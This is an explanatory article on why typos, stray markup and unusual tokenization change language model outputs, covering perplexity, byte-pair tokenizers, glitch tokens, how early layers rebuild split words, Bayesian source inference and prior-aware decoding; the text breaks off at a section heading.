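# Out-of-distribution inputs and weaker priors in language models: why unusual formatting changes behaviour without an adversary

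## What counts as an unusual input, and what a prior is

A large language model is a program that continues text: given some words, it computes how probable every possible next piece of text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training on top. Their answers depend on what a user asks and, to a smaller extent, on how the request looks. Here is one question in four forms:

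- `What is the boiling point of water at sea level, in degrees Celsius?`
- `waht is teh boilng point of watr at sea levl, in degres celsius`
- `<div class="q"><p>What is the boiling point of water at sea level, in degrees Celsius?</td></spn>`
- `Date: 2019-03-14 | Office: 12 Mill Lane, Leeds | Ref: 00481-B | What is the boiling point of water at sea level, in degrees Celsius?`

The correct answer is 100 each time, and only the surface form differs. Surface form is everything about a text except its meaning, including spacing, case, punctuation, markup, spelling and sentence structure. A non-semantic perturbation is a change of surface form that leaves the task and its correct answer the same. A current model will almost certainly answer 100 all four times on a question this easy, but over thousands of harder questions, such changes lower accuracy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues,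 2026) found that typos alone lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from late 2025, by roughly 2% on a standard multiple-choice exam.

A common explanation is that strange input weakens the model's priors. "Strange" and "prior" each have several meanings, so nobody can test that claim until both words are defined.

### From text to probabilities

A model reads text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer string is split into several. At each step the model produces a next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of the whole generated text is therefore the product p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_N(y_N), where y_n is the nth generated token and p_n is the next-token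 distribution given the prompt and all earlier generated tokens.

These probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model will continue any kind of document. Post-training then uses a much smaller set of example conversations and feedback to turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps a certain tone.

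Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If a model answers yes with probability 0.9 and no with probability 0.1, the entropy is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. At 0.6 and 0.4 it is 0.97 bits, and at 0.5 and 0.5 it is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes.

High entropy means that a model is uncertain, but not necessarily that it is wrong. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. If typos lower both its confidence and its accuracy from 90% to 60%, its entropy rises but it remains calibrated. The worrying case is when accuracy falls but confidence does not.

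### Unfamiliar to which training, and by how much

An out-of-distribution input is an input of a kind that was rare or absent in the model's training data. The category has no sharp boundary. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) scored whole datasets by training a small classifier to distinguish the original training data from the new data, then averaging the probability it assigned to the new data being new. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier cannot distinguish the two, and 1 means that it always can. A question with a single typo would be near the bottom of such a scale, because typos are common on the web, and a question with half its words misspelled would be higher.

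Whether an input is unusual also depends on which training data it is compared with. Broken HTML and lines of dates and reference numbers are common on the web, so a base model's pretraining data probably contains many examples. Messages to an assistant that wrap a question in stray table tags are probably much rarer, so this kind of input is unusual only relative to the post-training data. Heavy random misspelling may well be rare in both. Developers seldom publish either dataset, so for most models this is an inference.

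### Form and content

"Out-of-distribution" has no agreed definition for text, as Arora, Huang and He (2021) pointed out in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They proposed dividing an input's features into semantic features, which help determine the right label, and background features, which do not. A flight-booking system faces a semantic shift when it receives a request for meal vouchers, a class of request it never learned. A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews faces a background shift when it is given book reviews, because "book" replaces "movie" while "best" still signals praise.

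The distinction matters when reading older results. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work in the field uses "out-of-distribution" to mean a shift in labels or meaning, and only some covers a shift in the inputs alone. So a method that detects unknown topics may fail to detect odd spacing.

Background shift is still broader than a change in surface form, since swapping films for books changes what the text is about. Whether a change is "only form" also depends on the question. The date line in the fourth version above doesn't affect the answer to a question about the boiling point of water, but it may change the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" Romanou and colleagues therefore count a change as preserving meaning if it keeps the expected answer the same and removes nothing needed to find it. They had a language model judge 100 samples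 for every pairing of benchmark and type of change, and for the riskiest types, such as typos and merged words, three expert annotators labelled a further 35. All the crucial information had survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. This is good evidence that their score losses come from form, though it is hard to rule out a few damaged questions in any study of this kind.

### Perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity

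Without access to the training data, researchers usually use the model's own probabilities to measure how surprising a text is. The surprise of a token is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to it. Log-perplexity is the average surprise per token, and perplexity is 2 raised to that average.

A sentence of four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 has surprises of 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits, which average 1.5 bits and give a perplexity of about 2.8. If the last word is misspelled so that its token has a probability of only 1/256, its surprise rises to 8 bits, the average to 3 bits and the perplexity to 8. *Grammar Specialization through Entropy Thresholds* (1994) describes perplexity as a generalised branching factor, so a perplexity of 8 is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely words at every step.

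Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, after a direct search of training data found too few matches. Only 9 of 108 prompts asking for the topic of a news article appeared word for word in the training data of OPT, an open model from Meta. On that task, prompts with lower perplexity under the largest OPT model tended to give higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.77. On film reviews, the correlation was weakly positive. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, compared perplexity with the published pretraining text of the OLMo models and found that it was highly correlated with how often a statement's word sequences occur there.

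Perplexity does not account for all of the harm. Haller and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to separate true from false statements using a model's internal activations. The more that typos, stray punctuation and inverted "Yoda" word order raised perplexity, the worse the probes generally did. Translation into French or Spanish hardly changed perplexity but hurt the probes more than those changes did. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025), a study of systems that look up documents before they answer, also found that typos raised perplexity, but concluded that the performance losses did not stem from how natural the text was to the model.

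### Why improbable text can be ordinary

A sequence's probability can also be a misleading measure of how unusual it is. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Over 100 flips, the most probable single sequence is 100 heads, yet anyone would be astonished to see it. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but it looks normal because there are so many sequences of that kind. The normal-looking sequences form what information theorists call the typical set, the sequences whose average surprise is close to the entropy of the process.

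So the useful comparison is between surprise and expected surprise. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves the corresponding result for language models. In a long text that a model generates, log-perplexity converges on the average entropy of the next-token distributions. Consider a list of random digits. If the model gives each digit a probability of 0.1, every digit carries 3.3 bits of surprise, but the entropy at each step is also 3.3 bits, so the list is typical even though it is hard to predict. A misspelling that carries 8 bits where the entropy is 1 bit, however, is much more surprising than expected. The theorem covers only text sampled from the model, so for human writing a gap between log-perplexity and entropy suggests that the text is unusual but doesn't prove it.

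Strange input can also look too probable to a model. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses image models that were trained on photographs of frogs, horses and ships but assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers, which they never produced when sampled. The same error occurs with text. Arora and colleagues used the perplexity of a small GPT-2 model to detect out-of-distribution examples, on a scale where 100 is perfect detection and 50 is chance. It scored 98.7 at separating business reviews from film reviews, but only 43.9 when the change was a spelling error in a single word. When the change was the phrase "and true is true" repeated five times, it scored 19.6, because repetition is easy to predict and the model rated the padded text as more likely than the original. That GPT-2 model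 dates from 2019 and has only 117 million parameters, and a modern model might detect a single typo more readily. A larger model would not obviously fix the problem with repetition, which follows from what perplexity measures.

### Three meanings of "weaker prior"

In statistics, a prior is the probability assigned to something before seeing the evidence. A language model's prior is what it predicts before the specific content of the input has its effect. For example, a text that opens with "Q:" makes a short factual reply likely whatever the question is. People who say that odd input "weakens the prior" may mean any of three things.

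One is uncertainty about the source. The right continuation depends on what kind of document, speaker or task the text comes from, and the model's implicit guess about this is called source inference. In an idealised form, the next-token distribution is a weighted average over possible sources. Suppose a quiz page would continue with "100" nine times in ten, and a leftover page template one time in ten. If the plain question makes the quiz page 95% likely, "100" gets a probability of 0.86. If stray HTML makes the two sources equally likely, that probability drops to 0.5. If both sources gave "100" the same probability, the HTML would not change it. On this account, entropy rises only where the candidate sources disagree, and a clear cue about the source should bring it back down.

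Another possibility is that the model falls back to a default. Kang and colleagues found, mostly in image classifiers, that outputs on unfamiliar input often drift towards the best guess one could make without seeing the input. If that happens in a language model, its answers to different questions should become more alike, though they need not be uncertain. If 90% of the training answers were "no", the default gives "no" a probability of 90%, with the same entropy as before, 0.47 bits. "Weaker" is an odd word for this, because the base rate now influences the answer more and the input less.

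The third is that habits from post-training weaken, and the assistant behaves more like its base model. It might continue the HTML page instead of answering, or comply with a request it would normally refuse. A forum post, *the base model lens*, suggests that some base-model habits, such as matching the register of the user's prompt, appear even in ordinary chats, though its author is not confident of that example and offers no measurements. If this third explanation is right, the assistant's next-token distribution should move towards its base model's on unusual input. Accuracy might not change, and entropy could rise or fall.

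A rise in entropy alone would not distinguish between these accounts. Keeping the unusual format fixed while changing the question helps. The answers converge if the model has fallen back to a default, but still depend on the question if the model is merely uncertain. Testing for a loss of post-training habits requires a base model for comparison, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

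### Accident and attack

All four versions of the boiling-point question could reach a model by accident, from a hurried typist, a careless copy-and-paste or a program that attaches a header to every message. An adversarial input is one somebody chose because it makes the model fail. The same string could be either, so the distinction depends on how the input came about. Kang and colleagues report adversarial inputs as an exception to the drift towards a default, so findings from attacks need checking before they are applied to accidental inputs.

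Much of the research falls between the two. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) covers only prompt formats that a "non-adversarial user" might plausibly choose. It treats two formats as equivalent if they have the same structure and field names and differ only in details such as separators, spacing, capital letters or numbering style. The method then searches these formats for the best and the worst, and the gap between the two can grow but not shrink as more formats are added. The gap shows how much performance an unlucky user could lose, and an average user will usually lose less. Haller and colleagues similarly acknowledge that ordinary users are unlikely to type their punctuation noise, which they chose to move text away from the training data.

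## How unusual text is split into tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before the model processes it, so the model receives a change in spelling or formatting only as a different sequence of tokens. One wrong letter can replace a familiar token with two or three unrelated ones.

### From letters to tokens

Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. To build the vocabulary, software splits a large body of text into bytes. An English letter takes one byte, and many other characters take several. The software then merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. Merges do not cross from one word into the next, and a space usually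 belongs to the word after it, so " cat" with its space is a single token.

A toy tokenizer with six merges shows how a typo changes the way a word is split. Its merges, in order, are o+u, y+ou, n+g, you+ng, n+e and ne+g. The word "young" starts as y·o·u·n·g and becomes y·ou·n·g, then you·n·g, then you·ng and finally young. In "youneg", the first two merges still apply, but the extra "e" separates "n" from "g", so "ng" never forms. The last two merges then build "neg", giving you·neg. The table also includes a stray space and a zero-width space, an invisible character that can survive copying and pasting from a web page. The symbol ␣ marks a visible space.

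| Text | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| `young` | young | 1 |
| `youneg` | you · neg | 2 |
| `yo ung` | y · o · ␣ · u · ng | 5 |
| `yo`, zero-width space, `ung` | y · o · three separate bytes · u · ng | 7 |

A real vocabulary has far more merges and would produce fewer pieces, but a character inserted inside a word still breaks it up in the same way. An extra space between two words changes the tokens less, because the tokenizer usually gives that space its own token and leaves the words whole.

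Correct text also splits awkwardly. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives examples from Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Its tokenizer turns "Hawaii" into Hawai·i but "hawaii" into ha·w·ai·i, and it cuts "northeastern" into n·ort·he·astern, splitting both "north" and "east". A model therefore constantly has to assemble words from meaningless pieces, which helps it handle unusual input.

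### Prompts that end in the middle of a token

If a prompt stops at "youn", the toy tokenizer splits it into you·n, and the obvious next token is "g". But in training the tokenizer always encoded "young" as a single token, so the model never saw "g" follow you·n and gives it a low probability. Zheng and colleagues call this the partial token problem and cite several studies that found it in leading models.

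A trailing space causes the same difficulty. After `The capital of France is`, the natural next token is `␣Paris`, which includes the space. If the prompt already ends in a space, the tokenizer makes that space a separate token, and the natural next token is `Paris` without one. Tokenized training text seldom contains a separate space token followed by `Paris`, because the tokenizer would have joined the space to the word.

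Prompts that end partway through a token are most likely to cause problems for base models and for tools that complete code or text. In a chat, fixed markers close the user's message before the answer begins, so the model doesn't have to finish the user's last token. According to Zheng and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek randomly split some punctuation tokens while training its V3 model to reduce the problem, but published no experiment that isolates the effect.

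### The same text with a different split

Retokenization changes how a text is split into tokens without changing any of its bytes. A typo changes both the letters and the split, so its effect could come from either. If the vocabulary contains the pieces, "cat" can reach the model as cat, c·at or c·a·t. The split the tokenizer produces is the canonical tokenization, and models train almost exclusively on it. Nobody can cause a retokenization by typing, but Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) point out in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* that one can arise when a developer alters the vocabulary after pretraining.

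Zheng and colleagues tested assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 20 benchmarks and found that they kept most of their usual performance when text was split in unfamiliar ways. Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% under random splits and 90.8% when every character was its own token. Llama-3.1 kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2 kept 73.1% and 62.0%. An unfamiliar split can even improve performance. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left. When the researchers grouped them from the right, as people do when writing large numbers, accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

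Those results are mostly for English, and results in other languages look worse. In Ghosh and Jyothi's tests of 27 languages, Gemma-3-12B lost an average of 9.9% of its score under random splits, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8%. Scores tended to fall more in languages where the tokenizer already breaks words into more pieces.

### What retokenization does inside a model

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, measured how far a different split moves a model's internal state. They used prompts from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises, and re-split each token with a probability of 0.5. At each layer of OLMo-2-7B, they recorded the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which is the list of numbers the layer computes for that token. The displacement is x = h′ − h, where h is the hidden state for the canonical prompt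 and h′ is the hidden state for the re-split one.

They then summarised the displacements over many re-splits by the length of their average, which measures any consistent shift in one direction, and by their variance, which measures the scatter around that average. If one split moves the state two units left and another moves it two units right, the average is zero but the variance is not.

During pretraining, the average displacement shrank in every layer except the last, layer 32, where it grew. The variance also fell substantially, though neither measure reached zero. OLMo-2 thus learned to process different splits of the same text similarly, although it was not trained to do so.

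The growth in layer 32 is harder to interpret. That layer differs from layer 31 only by a normalisation step, which rescales the state just before the model converts it into next-token probabilities, so some of the growth may come from the rescaling rather than new computation. The measure is also an absolute distance, so it does not show how large the displacement is relative to the state.

Typos gave similar results. Jain and colleagues replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or doubled it, then tokenized the text normally. The average displacement again settled down in every layer except the last, where it grew.

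To find out whether the remaining differences affect answers, they gave the assistant version of OLMo-2-7B many re-split copies of each exercise and always took the most probable next token. They scored the results with a standard measure for code, the chance that k attempts drawn at random from n include at least one success. If c of the n attempts succeed, this chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 10 attempts and k = 3, it is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Random sampling of answers to the normal prompt did best at every value of k, followed by misspelled prompts and then re-split prompts. However, re-split prompts led to correct answers on a few exercises that random sampling did not solve.

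Retokenization probably broke up more of the text than typos did, because the researchers confined typos to the written description inside each exercise and the retokenized prompts were longer than the misspelled ones. The results therefore don't show that a typo does less harm than retokenization. The researchers think typos lead the model to a wider range of solutions because they change the wording as well as the split.

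### What post-training adds

Jain and colleagues also measured HumanEval scores at each stage of training. Scores on normal and re-split prompts both rose gradually during pretraining, then jumped at supervised fine-tuning, the post-training stage in which the model learns from example answers. Training on preferences between answers raised them further, but the final stage, reinforcement learning, added little. Scores on re-split prompts stayed lower throughout. Because the two scores rose together, this result alone doesn't show whether the model became more tolerant of odd splits or only better at programming.

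Zheng and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they gave base models a prompt split into single characters, the output was garbled. One reply to a recipe request began "I aam glade tio hear". At best, 31.7% of the models' words were among the 10,000 most common in English. Supervised fine-tuning alone fixed most of the problem.

The base models still understood the words. Asked to repeat an oddly split word, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the assistant version 92.0%. The researchers also showed each model a correctly spelled word with an odd split beside a real misspelling, and asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the assistant 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that both models recover the word but treat the text as misspelled. A base model continues a misspelled document with more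 misspellings, whereas an assistant has learned to answer fluently however the question looks.

Their fine-tuning experiments support this. A small Llama model learned to handle odd splits when its training examples kept the instruction and the response apart, even with plain "Question" and "Answer" labels. When the researchers joined the two without any label, the share of common English words in its output fell from 78.6% to 7.0%. The separation seems to keep the user's apparent spelling out of the reply. Without it, the model can continue the user's text as if it were misspelled, even though it has lost no word knowledge.

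### How early layers rebuild words

Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo are transformers, networks that pass each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward step transforms each position separately. When a word is split into several tokens, these steps can combine them into a representation of the whole word, usually at the position of the last token.

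Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this process in Llama2-7B. They took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, split each into two tokens, and compared the late-layer state at the second token with the state for the intact word. Some splits produced a close match and others did not. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, po·or reached a similarity of 0.91 with "poor", but err·or reached only 0.48 with "error".

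They then copied internal signals from a successful word into a failed one. When the two words shared their second piece, copying the output of the attention step in layer 1 (the second of 32 layers, since numbering starts at zero) closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. When they shared their first piece, copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the output of the feed-forward step in the same layer closed 53% of the gap. Attention thus brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward step combines it with the last one. The two steps played the same roles in twelve models from eight families.

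The way a word is split can cause a model to predict the wrong continuation. After ad·vanced, Llama2-7B predicted continuations such as "technology", much as it did after the intact word. After advance·d, it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the final "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". The last piece matters a great deal, and errors are more likely when that piece commonly begins other words.

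Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether models need these rebuilt words. They split questions into single characters and removed the component of the hidden states that pointed towards the original word. Accuracy dropped sharply when they did this from the early layers onwards, but hardly changed when they started later. Blocking attention between characters of the same word had a similar effect, and when they blocked it in the first five layers, they could also recover fewer words from the hidden states.

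However, the amount of recovery does not predict accuracy across model families. On an easy science exam, the researchers could recover at most 53.8% of the original tokens in Qwen2.5-7B, which lost only 2.3 points of accuracy. They recovered 69.9% in Llama-3.2-3B, which lost 35.8 points. Timing may explain part of this difference, since Llama rebuilt only about a quarter of its words in the early layers and most of the rest too late to help. The method may also miss words that Qwen represents in another form. Within a family, larger models rebuilt words earlier and lost less accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.7 at 3 billion.

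### Typos are harder to repair than odd splits

Retokenizing a word keeps all its letters in order, whereas a typo alters the spelling and so leaves less evidence of which word was meant. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, measured the difference in Llama2-7B. They took words that normally form one token and either split them at random or introduced a typo by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter. At each layer they checked whether the hidden state at the last token was closer to the original word than to any other vocabulary entry. It was in at least one layer for 93.2% of split words and 66% of misspelled words. At the best single layer, around the fifteenth, the figures were over 80% and about 40%.

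These numbers probably understate how often the model interprets a typo correctly, because the test checks for the correct word at one position, while the model can also use the rest of the sentence. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that handle typos. They asked models for the word that matches a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan", and then inserted stray characters into the definition.

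The researchers compared each misspelled definition with two controls to separate the effect of wrong letters from the effect of extra tokens. One control was the clean text, and the other was correctly spelled but split into as many tokens as the misspelled version, for example y·oung to match you·neg. A neuron here is a single unit inside a feed-forward step, and its typo score was its average activation on misspelled text minus the higher of its averages on the two controls. The researchers called the top 0.5% "typo neurons".

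Typo repair also happens outside the early layers. All the models had many typo neurons in their middle layers, where a model uses context from the wider sentence. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had more in their late layers.

The name "typo neurons" is too narrow, though, because these neurons appear to do general language processing that the model relies on more when the input contains typos. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, switching them off lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, and on clean ones from 100% to 84%. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed either figure by at most 2 points. Tsuji and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a neuron that repairs a typo from one that the typo has disrupted.

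### Tokens that training barely touched

A model can rebuild a word from its tokens only if each one carries some information, but a few tokens carry almost none. In early 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins found such tokens while grouping the vocabulary of GPT models by embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network. Strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint" repeatedly appeared near the centre of all 50,257 embeddings.

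When the researchers asked models to repeat these strings, ChatGPT answered " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute", and an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." Other replies included "I can't hear you" and strings of unrelated letters.

The usual explanation is a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text gets its own token, but if it hardly occurs in the training text, the token's embedding stays close to its random starting value. Busigin and Pinter cite later work by Land and Bartolo (2024) that links anomalous outputs to these under-trained tokens.

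In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins searched for problem tokens in two ways. They measured how close each token's embedding was to the centre, which requires access to the model's weights, and they asked the model to repeat tokens. They ran the repetition test on all 50,257 tokens with GPT-3, gave the few thousand failures to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and ended up with 374 problem tokens. They judged about 133 of these "truly weird". The other 241 or so were mostly fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". This is a different fault, because the model has learned the fragment well but almost never processes it alone.

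The final list of 141 candidates included " SolidGoldMagikarp", which most people will never type, but also many control characters and a zero-width space preceded by an ordinary space. Text copied from a web page or exported from another program can contain these by accident. For a model with this vocabulary, an invisible character could therefore insert a token whose meaning the model never learned, in addition to breaking up a word.

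ChatGPT's behaviour had changed by 14 February 2023, apparently because OpenAI had patched it, although an older GPT-3 model still gave strange replies. The list belongs to one vocabulary, so we can't tell from it whether models from 2025 and 2026 have the same weakness. The weakness can recur whenever a developer builds a vocabulary from one collection of text and trains the model on another. Anyone can run both checks on a model with public weights.

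### What the layers can and cannot repair

Early layers are best at recovering a word from an unusual split when the word is English and correctly spelled, particularly in larger models. They do worse when the last piece looks like the beginning of another word. Recovering the intended word from a typo also requires the middle layers and the surrounding sentence. Some typos, such as "form" for "from", produce ordinary tokens, so the model can detect them only from context.

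Reassembling split text cannot recover the meaning of a token that barely appeared in the training data. It also cannot fix a prompt that ends partway through a token, because the problem there is what the model must write next.

Stray markup, dates and addresses need not disrupt tokenization. When broken HTML surrounds the boiling-point question, the words of the question keep their normal tokens, and most of the tags consist of familiar tokens too. The early layers have little to repair, so if the HTML changes the answer, the more likely cause is what the model infers about the source of the text. Successful repair does not remove clues about the source either. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested could repeat an oddly split word correctly and still mistake it for a misspelling.

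## How a model guesses what kind of text it is reading

After the early layers rebuild the words of a prompt, the model must predict what follows. In the mixture account, the formal version of source inference, this prediction is a weighted average over the kinds of text the prompt might come from.

### The formula and an example

If z stands for a possible source, the account is:

p(next | text) = Σ_z p(next | z, text) × p(z | text)

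The first factor is the probability of a continuation if the text comes from source z. The second is the weight of that source given the text so far. Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

p(z | text) ∝ p(text | z) × p(z)

The prior p(z) is the probability of source z before the model reads any text. The likelihood p(text | z) is the probability that source z would produce this text, including its spacing, spelling and markup. Multiplying the two for each source, then scaling the products to sum to 1, gives each source's weight.

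Suppose text comes from only two sources: help pages, with a prior of 0.95, and corrupted scrapes (the jumbled output of programs that copy web pages), with a prior of 0.05. A help page gives the right answer with probability 0.9, and a scrape with probability 0.3. The question's wording is equally likely in both, so only its form can shift the weights on the two sources. In the third row, the scrape's probability of giving the right answer also drops to 0.01.

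| Form of the question | Likelihood on a help page | Likelihood in a scrape | Weight of the help page | Probability of the right answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.48 bits |
| Broken | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.97 bits |
| Badly broken, useless scrape | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.18 bits |
| Equally rare in both | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.56 bits |

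For the broken form, the help page scores 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000095 and the scrape scores 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The help page therefore gets 16% of the total, and the probability of the right answer is 0.16 × 0.9 + 0.84 × 0.3, or about 0.40. Entropy doubles if we count the right answer as one outcome and everything else as the other.

In the third row, the right answer almost disappears, but entropy falls below its value for the clean question. The model is now confident that something else comes next. An odd form can therefore replace one expectation with another as well as weaken it, and a test that looked only for rising entropy would miss the worse of the two failures. (If the scrape could continue in many different ways, entropy over the whole vocabulary might still be high.)

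The last row shows that a very rare form can do little harm. This form is a thousand times less likely on a help page than the clean form, but it is just as unlikely in a scrape, so it provides no evidence about the source. That evidence depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which perplexity does not measure.

The prior in this example stays at 0.95 and 0.05 in every row, so it never weakens. The question's form changes only the weights that come out of Bayes' rule, and later text can change them back. If a clean sentence that is ten times more likely on a help page follows the broken question, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.40 to 0.69. A second such sentence raises it to 0.87.

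### Where the account comes from

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) introduced this formula in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain a different puzzle, which is how language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody trained it on lists of that kind. Xie and colleagues proposed that the model infers a hidden "concept" that the examples share, such as the style of a short biography. According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post on the paper, a concept covers format as well as topic.

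A prompt made of examples is itself unusual text. Biographies move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, whereas the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues mention the choice of separator between examples as another source of mismatch. They proved that the predictor still settles on the right concept as the number of examples grows, provided each example carries enough evidence. For every rival concept θ, the condition is

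Σ_j KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

where θ* is the right concept. The left side adds up, token by token, how strongly an example favours the right concept over the rival. The right side is the error that the unnatural joins can introduce. Longer examples increase the left side and leave the right side alone.

The proof assumes that no separator is much more likely under one concept than under another. Stray markup may violate this assumption because it is much more common in some kinds of document than in others. One error term grows with that imbalance, so overcoming a misleading format takes more evidence. The theorem also concerns the limit of many examples, and a user who sends one oddly formatted question supplies no examples.

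To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five known concepts. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and did better when the examples were longer or more numerous. This ability disappeared when the training text came from a single concept or when the prompts came from concepts outside the training set. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's structure was distracting at first. In the worked example, an odd form similarly misleads the model until clearer evidence outweighs it.

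The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian reading of this ability and lists several later versions. Other evidence counts against taking that reading literally. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply priors for statistical models, cites work showing that language models violate the martingale property, which any exact Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, if such a learner gives heads a probability of 0.6 and then sees a flip drawn from its own prediction, its prediction for the next flip should still average 0.6. So the formula at best approximates what real models compute, though a model could still use form as a clue to the source without updating by exactly the right amount.

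### Multiplying the sources instead of averaging them

A mixture adds up the sources, so an answer survives if even one well-weighted source supports it. Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, multiply two predictions instead:

p_M ∝ p_C^γ × p_L^(1−γ)

Here p_M is the model's actual prediction, p_C is the right continuation given the whole prompt, and p_L is the continuation that a familiar local pattern suggests. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative influence of p_C and p_L. This is a product of experts, so a near-zero probability from either component sharply lowers the combined probability. Suppose the help page gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the useless scrape gives it 0.01. With equal influence, an average gives 0.46 and a product gives 0.23.

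Douglas and colleagues developed the idea of a "strong prior" to explain why models abandon an instruction partway through a common sequence. In September 2024, they asked GPT-4o for the numbers up to 30 without the multiples of 13. It left out 13 but included 26, presumably because by then the run of consecutive numbers had more influence than the instruction. Data D induces a strong prior relative to a task description T if p_M(· | T, D) ≈ p_M(· | D), so that deleting the instruction would hardly change the output.

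By this definition, a page of broken HTML induces a strong prior if the model continues the HTML whatever the user asked for. The same behaviour could also be called a weakened prior, meaning that the model's habit of answering questions has lost influence. These descriptions are compatible because they refer to different priors.

The product form also suggests a remedy. Douglas and colleagues ran each model twice, once on the full prompt and once without the instruction, and exaggerated the difference. If l_M and l_L are the logits (unscaled log-probabilities) from the first and second runs, the corrected logits are l_M + α(l_M − l_L). In the example above, the product gives the right answer odds of 0.30 to 1, and the scrape gives it odds of 1 to 99. Setting α to 1 squares the first odds and divides by the second, which restores odds of about 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9.

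The method improved results in 41 of 44 combinations of eleven models and four sets of tasks, with a median gain of 40 percentage points. The gains are good evidence that local patterns were pulling these models away from their instructions. They are weaker evidence that the models combine influences as a product, since subtracting an unwanted influence could help even if the models combined them some other way. The prompts also contained competing patterns rather than damaged text.

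### Sentence patterns as clues to the subject

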